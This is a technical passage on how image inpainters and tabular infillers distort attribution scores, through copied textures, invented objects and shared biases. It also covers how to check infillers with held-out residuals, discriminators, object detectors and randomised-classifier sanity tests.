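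Looking at the 89 images would answer much of this. If they contain newly painted birds, restoration is the likely cause. If not, the next step is to widen the mask by 5 to 20 pixels, which *Aligned Stable Inpainting* suggests for removing leftover detail. If the classifier then stops predicting the species, the edges were probably responsible, although the wider mask also hides a little more background. If it still predicts the species when no part of a bird is in the picture, the background is enough to produce that prediction.

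Whether 8.9% is too high is a separate question, because $p$ does not require the bird to disappear. People took these photographs because there was a bird, so most similar pictures with a branch in front of blurred leaves probably have a bird on the branch. An inpainter that almost always paints leaves may put the bird back too rarely, which would make the bird's score too high.

### Copying the object into its surroundings

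Agarwal and Nguyen also reversed the task by keeping the bird in 50 photographs and having the same inpainter fill in the background. Its results had looked realistic when the bird was removed, but now it pasted feathers and beaks around the bird. They show examples but do not count how many of the 50 images had this fault.

They point out that DeepFill-v1 was not trained to invent a background from a foreground object. Yuan and colleagues describe it as one of a group of inpainters that borrow texture from the visible surroundings, so its design also makes copying likely. Borrowing works well when a bird is missing from a tree, because the inpainter can fill the gap with leaves, but when only the bird is visible, it can, at best, borrow texture from the bird.

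Preservation searches create exactly this situation. Chang and colleagues' method looks for a set of pixels $V$ to keep, fills in everything else, and minimises

$$-s(x_V, z) + \lambda |V|, \qquad z \sim G(\cdot \mid x_V),$$

where $s$ is the log-odds of the target class, $|V|$ is the number of pixels kept, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping more. The search therefore favours small regions that leave the classifier confident after infilling. It makes no difference to the formula whether the evidence for the class comes from the kept pixels or from the infill. A patch of wing can lower the total because the classifier recognises the wing, or because the inpainter spreads feathers across the rest of the picture.

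Chang and colleagues considered both types of search and preferred preservation because deletion gave heatmaps with more artefacts. They reasoned that with 999 other classes available, it is easy to find a change that raises one of them and lowers the target, while raising the target class by filling in missing pixels should be harder. This is a good argument for grey or noise, which are unlikely to look like a bird by chance, but a weaker one for an inpainter that has part of a bird to work from. Chang and colleagues also suggested that background texture might be easier for a generator to fit, but they used the same type of inpainter that later produced the feathers and beaks.

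Copying tends to make the important region on the heatmap too small. A few patches of plumage can be enough to keep the class, since the inpainter supplies the rest. Chang and colleagues found that their strongest inpainter gave the most compact heatmaps, and took this to mean that the method had found concentrated evidence, but copying could account for some of that compactness. In one test, they also hid parts of a goose's head and body that the search had kept, and the classifier's score fell. This confirms that the kept pixels mattered to the two models together, but not whether the classifier needed them directly or the inpainter needed them to generate more of the goose.

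The same ambiguity arises when a heatmap highlights the background. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, Chang and colleagues' heatmap highlighted part of the net around it. They suggest that the classifier uses the net as context. It may, but a visible net could also lead the inpainter to add other things that suggest fishing. Looking at the filled image helps reveal such additions. If the classifier still finds the target class when shown only the filled part, the infiller has supplied evidence of its own.

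A deletion search tries to lower the class score, which is harder when the infiller keeps restoring the deleted object. The search then has to remove more, and may delete shadows or neighbouring objects that the infiller relied on to restore it. The heatmap would show these as important to the classifier even if the classifier ignored them.

Agarwal and Nguyen argue that inpainters work better with deletion than with preservation, and their deletion method beat Chang's on several accuracy measures. For example, a box drawn around the heatmap failed to match the labelled object in 24.0% of images, compared with 27.9% for Chang's method. But the error rose only to 24.4% when their method used blur instead of an inpainter, so most of its lead must come from other differences between the two methods. The pasted feathers are therefore better evidence against preservation than these scores are.

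### Inventing objects

*Aligned Stable Inpainting* counts an object as unwanted if its probability, given the visible scene and any instructions, is below a chosen threshold. For an attribution score, however, an unlikely object is an error only if the infiller adds it more often than it would appear in real photographs.

One cause is how developers train these models. They mask random parts of photographs and give the model a caption of the whole image. Sometimes the mask hides an entire object that the caption does not mention, and the model still has to reproduce it. According to *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, the model can then learn to treat some patterns in its starting noise as signs of an object. When a similar pattern appears later, the model paints something that neither the scene nor the caption called for.

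*OSOR* (2026) points out that general inpainters are also built to complete pictures rather than to remove objects from them. *ControlFill* (Jeon, 2025) notes that an inpainter can replace a masked object with another one, and that instructions such as "background" or "no objects" do not reliably prevent this. Jeon trains two prompts for the same network, one to add a plausible object and one to extend the background. The choice of prompt can therefore determine whether the filled region contains an object. When an inpainter takes a prompt, the prompt is part of $G$, and changing it can change the attribution score.

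*Aligned Stable Inpainting* also counts how often inpainters add objects. Its test set has 2,000 images of landscapes, buildings, interiors and everyday scenes, with irregular or object-shaped masks covering 20% to 80% of each image. Human judges and an AI model looked for objects that did not belong.

| Inpainter | Cases found by people | Cases found by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompt "background" | 274 | 675 |
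| FLUX-Fill | 27 | 72 |
| FLUX-Fill with the proposed correction | 5 | 50 |

The newer FLUX-Fill made about a tenth as many of these errors as Stable Diffusion 1.5, though it still failed on some scenes that looked easy. The AI judge was much stricter than the human judges, but both ranked the inpainters the same way. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what judged the infills.

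These counts also suggest roughly how much invented objects could change a score. If a share $h$ of the infills contains an invented object and the rest follow $p$, the score can be wrong by at most $h$. Counting each human-reported case as one image, $h$ is about 0.14 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.014 for FLUX-Fill. These are averages over many scenes, so an inpainter with a low overall rate may still add the same object to one photograph every time.

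Suppressing hallucinations can introduce another error. The correction in *Aligned Stable Inpainting* uses a second network that predicts a blurry average of what might fill the gap, and steers the inpainter towards it. The paper describes the effect as

$$G_\lambda(z \mid x_V) \propto G(z \mid x_V)\, e^{-\lambda d(z)^2},$$

where $d(z)$ is the distance between an infill and the blurry prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. This makes unusual infills less likely, including legitimate ones. Suppose 30% of real completions contain a certain object, the others show plain background, and the inpainter already gets this right. The average prediction is mostly background, so the object is further from it. If $D$ is the distance between the two completions and $\lambda D^2 = 2$, the object's share drops from 30% to about 16%. The correction gives a photo editor cleaner pictures,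 but here it would make the object's attribution score too high for any classifier that responds to the object.

An invented object usually shows up as an isolated spot on the heatmap, often over sky, water or a plain wall. If the object lowers the class probability, the plain region looks important. If the object belongs to the target class, the region can get a negative score, as though empty sky were evidence against the class. Such spots often change when the user draws new infills, because the object depends partly on the starting noise. A spot that stays the same may be real, or it may come from an object the inpainter adds every time, so the user still needs to check the infills.

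Besides adding objects, inpainters can leave a seam around the mask. Stable Diffusion and FLUX-Fill compress the image before filling it, and decompressing the result can shift its colours slightly. The seam appears when the original visible pixels are put back. In the same test, FLUX-Fill had slightly worse seams than Stable Diffusion 1.5 despite adding far fewer objects, though its seams were much better on another dataset. A classifier that reacts to the seam may give a small score to every region, whatever it contains.

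### Medical findings that appear or disappear

Medical researchers use "hallucination" for both invented and missing features. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) includes both in its definition, provided the feature is important, and shows a reconstructed knee scan in which a tear in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage, has disappeared. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) found both a plaque-like structure that was not in the reference CT scan and an area of fat that a network had rendered as air. The false air could mislead a radiologist, because even a small amount of air in the wrong place can be a warning sign.

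Both examples come from image restoration rather than inpainting. The networks turned a fast, incomplete or low-resolution scan into a clearer one, so they had some measurements of the area they were reconstructing, whereas an inpainter has none inside the mask. Inpainters very likely make similar mistakes, but their error rates could be quite different.

The rates also vary within restoration. In *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025), readers compared reconstructed scans of newborns with complete ones and found that the model rarely removed structure and that it added slight structure in a small percentage of cases. The study did not test whether those additions would have changed a diagnosis.

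*Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) gives two reasons for such errors. Some networks learn to make their output resemble a collection of good scans, and can add features common in that collection even when the patient does not have them. Training sets may also be too small or unrepresentative. In either case, the error is hard to spot because the result can look entirely normal.

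Mangussi, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting*, reviewed 60 studies, twelve of which deliberately replaced tumours or other abnormalities with healthy-looking tissue. Like the infiller that always painted open water, a model built for this shows how a classifier responds when the object is gone, but it does not sample from $p$. Swelling outside the mask may strongly suggest a tumour, and the classifier may never have been trained on scans with healthy tissue in the middle of such swelling. The tumour's score would then be too high, or would partly reflect the classifier's response to an unusual scan.

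The published quality measures do little to reveal such cases. Most of the twelve studies report how closely the infill matches a reference image pixel by pixel, which a small finding barely affects because it takes up few pixels. Mangussi and colleagues also list a system that uses inpainting to detect abnormalities in fetal ultrasound. Its infills had a structural similarity of 0.989 out of 1, but its score for separating normal from abnormal images was only 0.620, where 0.5 is chance.

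Their own benchmark shows that results can depend heavily on which pixels are missing. They trained and tested ten inpainters on brain scans missing either randomly scattered pixels or the brightest ones, which can include lesions. On a standard measure of pixel accuracy, one of the better models fell from 42.2 decibels with random pixels missing to 20.5 with the brightest missing, or about 150 times the squared error. The best model fell only from 45.0 to 40.0. Bright pixels often lie next to each other, so the larger gaps probably explain some of the drop. Even so, an inpainter that does well on random gaps may do badly on the regions a doctor wants to ask about.

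If an infill invents a sign of disease, a disease classifier's heatmap can give healthy tissue a negative score, and if an infill erases one, the heatmap can make a region look too important. A clinician who checks the infills needs to look for missing findings as well as added ones.

### Repeating what usually goes together

An infiller makes plausible images because it has learned what tends to occur together, including accidental patterns in its training data. If nearly every training photograph of a snowplough shows snow, the infiller may fill any gap in a snowy road with a plough, and any gap around a plough with snow. Those infills might match the training collection perfectly but would still be wrong for a council that wants to explain how its classifier handles photographs from a depot in July.

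In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) measured associations like these in Stable Diffusion 2. They used the model as a classifier by adding noise to an image and choosing the caption that best helped the model predict the noise. In one test, each picture showed two objects in their natural colours, such as a red strawberry and a yellow banana, and the model had to choose the colour of one of them. It was right 21% of the time and picked the other object's colour 64% of the time. They attribute this to learned associations, explaining that "strawberry" already implies red, so the model matches the colour in the caption to the remaining yellow.

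When Fathi and colleagues repeated the test with unnatural colours, such as orange strawberries and purple bananas, the model was right 62% of the time and picked the other object's colour 34% of the time. The change supports their explanation, because the usual pairing no longer helped. In another test, with altered backgrounds, the model's accuracy dropped far more than that of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text. They conclude that the tested model relies heavily on the background.

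These experiments did not involve infills or attribution scores. Fathi and colleagues suggest that image generation may have similar faults, since the same network does both jobs, but only direct measurements of infills would show how often they repeat such associations. Infillers are also not the only models with this problem, since OpenCLIP picked the wrong object's colour 87% of the time in the colour test. A classifier and an infiller can share an association, especially if they learned from the same data. Agarwal and Nguyen paired each classifier with an inpainter trained on the same dataset, which keeps the infills familiar to the classifier but makes shared biases more likely.

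Associations between people and roles can distort scores in the same way. Fathi and colleagues left social bias out of their study but refer to GDBench, an earlier benchmark that examines it in diffusion models by matching images with text. This evidence, too, is about image models in general, not attribution.

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a member of hospital staff is a nurse. For people in a certain uniform, it gives 0.80 if the face looks like a woman's and 0.40 if it looks like a man's. Half the staff who wear this uniform are women, but when the face is masked, the infiller generates a woman's face 90% of the time. This bias raises the average output from 0.60, the value with correct infills, to 0.76.

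For a photograph of a woman, the face should get a score of $0.80 - 0.60 = 0.20$, but the infiller lowers it to 0.04. An auditor would conclude that the classifier hardly uses the face and would miss the classifier's bias. For a photograph of a man, the same infiller changes the score from −0.20 to −0.36, which exaggerates the bias by overstating how much his face counts against him.

The two scores differ by 0.40 either way, because both photographs have the same visible part and therefore the same average over infills. Comparing matched photographs of women and men would reveal the classifier's bias even with this infiller. Real photographs rarely match so closely, and if the visible parts differ, the infills may differ too.

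This kind of error is hard to see on a single heatmap because the infills look realistic and the scores change little when the user draws more of them. Across many images, an object may look less important in its usual setting than in an unusual one, but a perfect infiller would often produce that pattern too. To check for the bias, the user can count how often the infiller paints a woman, a plough or snow, and compare this with how often each appears in photographs from the place where the classifier will be used. Held-out photographs from the infiller's training collection may not reveal the problem, because they can have the same skew.

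## Checking infills against real data

Nobody can look up the true conditional distribution for a photograph, but every unmasked photograph contains one sample from it, namely the content that was really there. This makes a direct check possible. Take real inputs that the infiller did not see in training, mask part of each one, draw infills, and compare the classifier's output on the original with its average output over the infills. The difference is the held-out residual:

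$$R = f(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_V, z_k).$$

The check uses the same formula as the attribution score, but for a different purpose. An explanation applies the formula to one photograph and one region of interest, whereas the check averages it over many photographs, which must be chosen without regard to what the mask hides.

That condition is easy to break. If a person traces each mask around a boat, every hidden region contains a boat, and the photographs no longer show how often real water has one. It is better to use the outline of a boat in one photograph as the mask in another. The infiller also must not receive hints about the hidden part, such as a caption describing the whole picture.

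### What the residuals measure

Write $m_p$ for the average of $f$ over real completions of a given visible part, and $m_G$ for its average over infills. The residual then splits into three pieces:

$$R = \underbrace{\big(f(x) - m_p\big)}_{\text{chance in the real content}} + \underbrace{\big(m_p - m_G\big)}_{\text{infiller's error}} + \underbrace{\Big(m_G - \tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k f(x_V, z_k)\Big)}_{\text{chance in the infills}}.$$

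The first and third pieces average to zero, so the mean residual over many inputs equals the mean of $m_p - m_G$. This is the infiller's average signed error, measured in the classifier's output, and also the average error in the attribution scores for those masks. A negative mean indicates that the scores are too low, which is the error restoration produces.

Squaring the residual keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling. The three pieces are uncorrelated, so for a given visible part

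$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \mathrm{Var}_p(f) + (m_p - m_G)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_G(f)}{K}.$$

The first term is the natural variance, which is how much the classifier's output varies over real completions of the same visible part. No infiller can remove it. The second term is the infiller's squared error, and the third comes from using a limited number of infills.

Suppose we have many photographs like the one in the boat example, and 30% of the masks hide a boat (output 0.85) while the rest hide open water (output 0.10). The natural variance of the output is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.75^2 = 0.118$.

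| Infiller | Mean residual | Mean squared residual, many infills | Mean squared residual, one infill | Mean residual, boat photos only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches real photographs | 0 | 0.118 | 0.236 | 0.525 |
| Boat 80% of the time | −0.375 | 0.259 | 0.349 | 0.150 |
| Always a boat | −0.525 | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0 |
| Always open water | +0.225 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.750 |
| Always a dock | +0.305 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.830 |

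With many infills, the squared residual ranks the five infillers correctly. It doesn't show how good any one of them is, because a score such as 0.211 includes an unknown amount of natural variance. That variance is the same for every infiller, so the difference between two scores equals the difference between the infillers' squared errors. For example, the infiller that paints a boat 80% of the time scores 0.048 worse than the dock painter because its squared error is 0.048 larger.

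The mean residual can be zero even when the infiller is wrong, because errors in different scenes can cancel. Suppose half the photographs show a harbour, where 60% of the gaps hide a boat, and half show open sea, where none do. An infiller that paints a boat 30% of the time in both places has mean residuals of +0.225 in the harbour and −0.225 at sea, which average to zero. The mean squared residual is 0.118, compared with 0.068 for a perfect infiller, so it reveals the error. Calculating the mean residual separately for each kind of scene also reveals the error, and shows its direction.

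Photographs have to be grouped using only their visible parts. They can be grouped by type of scene or by the average output over their infills, which depends only on the visible part and chance. If the output in a group averages 0.70 on the infills and 0.325 on the originals, the infiller is raising the output in that group.

The check needs a fair number of photographs because residuals vary even with a perfect infiller. In the boat example, single residuals would then have a standard deviation of 0.34, so the mean over 100 photographs would have a standard error of about 0.034. A hundred photographs are therefore plenty to detect an error of −0.375, but detecting one of 0.02 would take more than a thousand. The infills don't depend on $f$, so someone with several classifiers to explain can generate them once and reuse them.

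### Too few infills reward a predictable infiller

With one infill per photograph, the perfect infiller's squared residual doubles to 0.236. The dock painter's stays at 0.211, because it paints the same thing every time and $\mathrm{Var}_G(f)$ is zero. Comparing single infills would therefore rank the dock painter, which is always wrong, above the perfect infiller. Two infills are enough to put the perfect infiller ahead of the dock painter, and three put it ahead of the one that always paints open water. It takes more infills to rank infillers correctly when they are closer in quality.

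We can remove the extra term on average by subtracting $1/K$ times the variance of $f$ over the $K$ infills from the squared residual. We can also multiply two residuals, one from each half of the infills, as in Gnasso's correction for squared importance scores.

### Keeping only photographs of the target class

The check is misleading when run only on photographs that contain the object, which are the ones people want explained. In the last column of the table, the perfect infiller has a mean residual of 0.525, the one that restores the boat too often has 0.15, and the one that always paints a boat has zero, which looks perfect.

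The perfect infiller is as good as before. Its positive residuals on boat photographs balance residuals of −0.225 on open-water photographs, but selecting by class removed the open-water photographs. When every hidden region contains a boat, the best guess is always a boat, so this selection favors infillers that restore the boat. Keeping only photographs that the classifier labels correctly or with high confidence has a similar effect when the label depends on the hidden part.

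Chang and colleagues score infills by the probability the classifier then assigns to the correct class, so their test can favour an infiller that invents the object. Both of their neural inpainters scored higher than a constant colour, blur and noise, but only scattered pixels were missing in their experiment. If the whole boat were masked, the perfect infiller would score 0.325 and the one that always paints a boat would score 0.85. Their test would become a held-out residual if it included photographs without boats and subtracted the classifier's output on the infilled image from its output on the original.

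### Realistic pictures and matching pixels

Judging infills by how real they look can expose seams and smears, but not how often boats appear.

Many inpainting studies evaluate an infill by comparing it with the original pixels. *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Inpainting* (2022) argues that this comparison is reasonable only for fairly small holes in the background. When the hole covers a foreground object, a good infill may have nothing in common with the original pixels.

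A further problem for attribution is that pixel error favours the wrong distribution. Let $D^2$ be the squared pixel difference between a picture with the boat and one with open water, and ignore all other variation. A perfect infiller paints the wrong one 42% of the time, so its expected error is $0.42D^2$. Always painting open water gives $0.30D^2$, and painting a faint ghost of a boat, 30% boat and 70% water, gives $0.21D^2$. The ghost, which never occurs in real pictures, therefore scores best of the three, and the correct infiller scores worst. Chang and colleagues found that one of their inpainters worked better when they used its average prediction instead of a random sample, but an average prediction discards the variation that $p$ describes.

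*Object Remover Performance Evaluation Methods using Class-wise Object Removal Images* (2024) used an inpainter to remove all the people from photographs in COCO, a large public collection, with masks of different widths. Measures that compared the results with the original images gave the best scores to masks that had not been widened, because such measures give credit for any part of a person left behind. The paper's own method compared the results with real images containing no people. It gave the best score to a wider mask, which had erased the people more plausibly.

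### Comparing sets of images

The paper's method compares two collections of pictures instead of pairs, and the same idea suits attribution with a different reference collection. If the infills follow $p$, real photographs with one region refilled have exactly the same distribution as the originals, so any reliable difference between the two sets is a fault in the infiller. The reference set must therefore be ordinary photographs, with and without the object. If it contained no people, for example, a perfect infiller would appear faulty because it sometimes painted a person.

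A two-sample test checks for such differences. One version trains a second classifier, the discriminator, to separate originals from infilled images and measures its accuracy on new examples. If the sets match, it can do no better than 50%. In the boat example, the best possible discriminator is right 75% of the time for the infiller that paints a boat 80% of the time, 85% for the one that always paints a boat, and 100% for the dock painter. The test ranks the dock painter last because its result, like the total variation distance, doesn't depend on how the classifier being explained reacts. With photographs, fine noise alone may raise the discriminator's accuracy to 100%.

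Another common measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the average image features of two sets and how those features vary. Over whole images, FID can miss a change in a small region because the untouched pixels are identical in both sets. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026), which paints artificial disease into healthy scans, suggests restricting FID to the masked area or using a separately trained disease classifier, because both would be more sensitive to what the lesion contains. But a crop that is too tight can hide a mismatch between the infill and its surroundings, such as a realistic boat in the middle of a road.

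The comparison can also use only the outputs of $f$, which removes differences that don't affect the classifier's output. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues did this in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), using simulated data whose true distribution they knew. Each of 10,000 rows had 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features took the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy.

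When Frye and colleagues filled hidden features from the true conditional distribution, the model's outputs had the same distribution as on real rows. Copying the hidden features from unrelated rows instead produced outliers in the outputs. A correct explanation should give the five highest scores to the first five features. With copied values, a quarter of the explanations failed to do so at the lowest noise level and two-thirds failed at the highest. The error rate was far lower with infills from the true conditional distribution.

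An infiller can produce the right mix of outputs overall and still be wrong for particular scenes. The infiller that paints a boat in 30% of harbours and 30% of open seas would pass a test that pools all the images. A test on outputs therefore needs to group images by visible scene, as the mean residual test does.

### Measuring drift in tables

Zhao and colleagues developed a two-sample measure of what they call distribution drift for tables. They build hybrid rows by keeping some columns of a real row and filling in the others. They choose the number of columns to keep uniformly, from none to all but one, to match the weights in the Shapley formula. A discriminator then scores how real each real and hybrid row looks, and the drift is the total variation distance between the two sets of scores.

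They tried four simple fills on the bike-rental and census datasets.

| How the hidden columns are filled | Drift, bike rentals | Drift, census |
|---|---|---|
| All copied from one random row | 0.578 | 0.524 |
| Fixed values | 0.696 | 0.804 |
| Each copied from a different random row | 0.770 | 0.729 |
| Random values from each column's range | 0.868 | 0.903 |

The control compared training rows with test rows, and their scores overlapped. All four infilling methods drifted by more than half the maximum. Copying from a single row did best, probably because the copied columns fit each other, though they may not fit the columns that were kept.

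A low drift would be less informative than these high ones. Reducing each row to a single score can hide differences but not create them, so apart from sampling noise, the measured drift is a lower limit on the true distance. Zhao and colleagues also trained one discriminator for all four fills, with only random-value hybrids as examples of unreal rows. This makes the four figures comparable, but the discriminator could easily miss a generative infiller's subtler mistakes. Training a new discriminator on the infiller's own output would be a better way to detect them.

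Like the image discriminator, the drift measure doesn't take $f$ into account. Zhao and colleagues offer it as an indirect test for structural bias. Held-out residuals are more direct. They give the infiller's average error over many rows, in the units of the explanation, but not its error for any single row.

### Counting objects with a separate detector

A large residual shows that something is wrong with the infills but not what. An object detector can help, provided it is a different model from the classifier being examined. We can compare how often it finds each kind of object in the masked regions of the original photographs and in the same regions after infilling. For the infiller that restores too much, the detector should find boats in about 30% of the originals and 80% of the infills.

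The detector doesn't have to be perfect. If it finds 90% of boats and mistakenly reports a boat in 5% of empty regions, the rates become 30.5% and 73%. The gap shrinks from 50 to 42.5 percentage points but keeps its direction. This assumes that the detector makes the same mistakes on infills as on photographs. A person can check that assumption on a small sample.

Developers of object-removal tools have automated part of this work. *OmniPaint* (2025) splits the filled area into segments, picks out those that look like objects, and uses features from a pretrained vision network to check whether each fits its surroundings. It adds a penalty for poor fit to a measure of how well the whole filled area matches the background.

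*ERASCORE* (2026) shows why the search for separate objects matters. It took images from two leading removal tools in which two AI judges had both reported invented content, and compared them with images of the same scenes in which neither had. It used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a score ranks a random faulty image as worse than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The score's object term reached an AUC of 0.86, while the other two terms together reached 0.61. When the object term treated the whole filled area as one candidate instead of searching it for objects, its AUC fell to 0.48.

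*ERASCORE* also constructed bad fills for 808 images. One kind pasted in a neighbouring block of the picture, and the score's local-appearance term penalised it less than the average real removal because copied pixels look real. The inpainter that spread feathers around a bird might score well on such a term for the same reason. Leaving out the object term lowered the score's overall rank correlation by only 0.0019, so a quality measure can do well on average and still miss most of the invented objects.

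Both scores count any unexpected object as a failure, so an infiller that never generated a boat would do very well on them. Attribution still requires comparing the object counts with those in real photographs.

### How infillers compare on held-out tables

Researchers have used squared residuals most thoroughly on tabular data. Frye and colleagues proposed the measure for Shapley values, averaging it over all classes and over sets of visible features, with the sets weighted by the Shapley weights. They compared three ways of handling hidden features. The first copies them from random rows, the second generates them with a model built on a variational autoencoder, and the third uses no infills and instead has a second model, called a surrogate, predict the classifier's average output.

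| Dataset | Random rows | Generative infiller | Surrogate | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The drug-use data has only ten yes-or-no features, so many people share the same visible answers. Frye and colleagues could therefore estimate the conditional distribution from matching rows, which gives a natural variance of 0.0436. The generative infiller looks only 15% better than random rows on the raw figures. Subtracting the natural variance leaves an excess of 0.0100 for the infiller and 0.0198 for random rows, so the infiller halves the squared error. Its typical error in the average output is the square root of 0.0100, or about 0.10, which is large for a probability.

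Even where the natural variance is unknown, the best method's score gives an upper limit on it, because the score includes that variance. On the digits, the surrogate scores about 0.0121, so the natural variance can't be more than that. The generative infiller's excess over the natural variance is therefore at least 0.0136, which is a typical error of about 0.12 or more. Some of that excess may be noise from using a finite number of infills rather than a fault in the infiller.

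A low squared residual is useful only if it goes with accurate explanations. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated data in *A comparative study of methods for estimating model-agnostic Shapley value explanations*. They generated eight features from a known distribution, trained models on 1,000 rows, and explained their predictions for 250 more. They could compute the true Shapley values, so they plotted each method's error against its squared residual. The relationship was fairly close to linear, and the methods ranked similarly, though not identically, on the two measures. One reason for the mismatch, they explain, is that errors at different sets of visible features can cancel in the Shapley formula.

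On real data, where the true values are unknown, the preprint *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) uses the squared residual to score the methods that fill in hidden values. Scores in different columns are not comparable, because the models predict different quantities.

| Infiller | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
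| Similar rows | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |

No infiller is best on every dataset. The Gaussian methods lead narrowly on the diabetes data, whose features are roughly Gaussian, but fall behind on the wine data, whose features are not. (The copula version assumes that the dependence between features is Gaussian, but not that each feature is.) Copying from similar rows is the weakest of the four serious methods on two datasets and the best on the third. Someone choosing an infiller for a new table would do better to compute the residuals on that table than to use whichever method performed best in a published study.

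On the wine data, a method that predicted the average output directly with random forests scored 0.071. By the same reasoning as before, the best infiller has a typical error of at least 0.13 on a quality scale from 0 to 10. Hardly anyone would mind an error that small on this scale, but an error of 0.10 in a probability could change an explanation.

The squared residual can also show when an infiller needs more training. In *Supplement to A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Model-Agnostic Shapley Value Explanations*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues trained the variational autoencoder on the abalone data. Its score improved from 1.340 after 200 passes through the data to 1.217 after 1,000 and 1.182 after 10,000, then stayed between 1.19 and 1.20 after 20,000 and 40,000. The last differences are probably noise, because when they trained one surrogate network ten times from different random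 starting points, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.007. A gap of 0.01 between two methods is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

The masks in the test should resemble those in the explanation. Olsen and Christensen found that TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables, did worse when a single model had to handle every set of visible features. They suspect that its pretraining included too few tables with entire columns missing. An image inpainter tested on small scattered holes may fail in the same way when an explanation hides half the picture. For tables, the R package *shapr*, available on CRAN, can plot the squared residual for several methods side by side.

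### One real completion for each photograph

For the photograph being explained, there is only one real completion to check against. Its residual is the attribution score itself, which can't distinguish restoration from redundancy. A mean residual of zero over a thousand other photographs makes restoration less likely, but the infiller may still fail on this one.

Unusual inputs are the most prone to error. In simulations by Olsen and colleagues, the same rows often had the largest errors whichever method was used, and many of those rows lay at the edge of the data, where training examples were sparse. There are too few such rows to change an average much. Grouping residuals by how unusual the visible part of the input is would help reveal these errors, though the rarest groups will contain too few inputs for a precise estimate.

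Testing on photographs that the infiller was trained on creates a different problem, because an infiller that had memorised them would restore each one exactly and get a squared residual of zero, better than the 0.118 of a perfect infiller. The training collections of large image generators may include the public photographs that researchers use for testing, so recent private photographs are safer.

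The most serious limit of these checks is that they can't detect a bias that the training data and the held-out data share. Suppose the infiller was trained on a sailing club's archive, where 80% of the photographs with this stretch of water have a boat in the gap, and the classifier will run on a harbour camera, where the figure is 30%. On held-out photographs from the archive, the infiller's mean residual is 0, and its squared residual is 0.09, all of it natural variance. A discriminator can't distinguish the infills from the originals, and a detector counts the same number of boats in both. On photographs from the harbour camera, the infiller's mean residual is −0.375.

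The check has to use photographs from the camera itself, including the many in which nothing is happening. People rarely keep those, so someone may have to collect them. Holding out more of the archive doesn't help, because every part of it has the same excess of boats.

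## Changing one model while holding the other fixed

Tests on real photographs estimate an infiller's average error, but each attribution score still depends on both the infiller and the model being explained. To see how each affects the score, we can replace one, keep the other, and recalculate it.

### Two classifiers and two infillers

We return to the photograph of the boat, with the boat masked, and compare two classifiers. The boat classifier relies on the boat, and it outputs 0.90 for the original, 0.85 for an infill with a boat, and 0.02 for an infill with a dock. The water classifier uses only the visible water, so it outputs 0.90 for all three images. We score the masked region for both classifiers, first with an infiller that always restores the boat and then with one that always paints a dock.

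| Classifier | Always a boat | Always a dock |
|---|---|---|
| Boat reader | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Water reader | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, only the infiller changes, and the score rises by 0.83. There is only one correct score for a given classifier and photograph, so at least one infiller must be off by half that difference, 0.415, or more. The four scores in the table can't show which one, because they would be the same whatever share of real photographs with this water had a boat in the masked area. If 30% do, the correct score is 0.575 and the restoring infiller is further off than the other, but if 95% do, the correct score is about 0.09 and the restoring infiller is nearly right.

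In the bottom row, the score stays at zero because the classifier doesn't use the region. A score can also stay the same because the two infillers produce similar infills, or because the classifier gives similar outputs for different ones. Agreement between scores is therefore more informative when the infills differ visibly.

Each column compares the two classifiers under one infiller. Their scores differ by 0.88 under the dock painter but only 0.05 under the restoring infiller, so a heatmap from the restoring infiller would barely distinguish a classifier that depends on the boat from one that doesn't use it. A large difference doesn't make the scores accurate, though. With boats in 30% of real photographs, a perfect infiller would produce a difference of 0.575, which is smaller than the dock painter's.

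With real models, nobody knows in advance which classifier uses the boat, so the test needs a second classifier that is certain to differ from the first. The easiest one to make is a classifier that has learned nothing.

### Randomising the classifier

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) compared heatmaps from a trained network with heatmaps from the same network after its learned weights were replaced with random numbers. One version of the test, cascading randomisation, starts at the output layer and works down until every layer is random. Another randomises a single layer each time and leaves the others as trained. If a heatmap hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the network learned, so it can't help anyone find faults in the network.

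They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. If a heatmap is the same for a network trained this way as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't explain how the images relate to their correct labels.

Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each pixel. Two of them, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, gave nearly the same heatmap no matter how much of the network was randomized. The heatmaps looked convincing because they followed the outlines of objects. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced very similar images.

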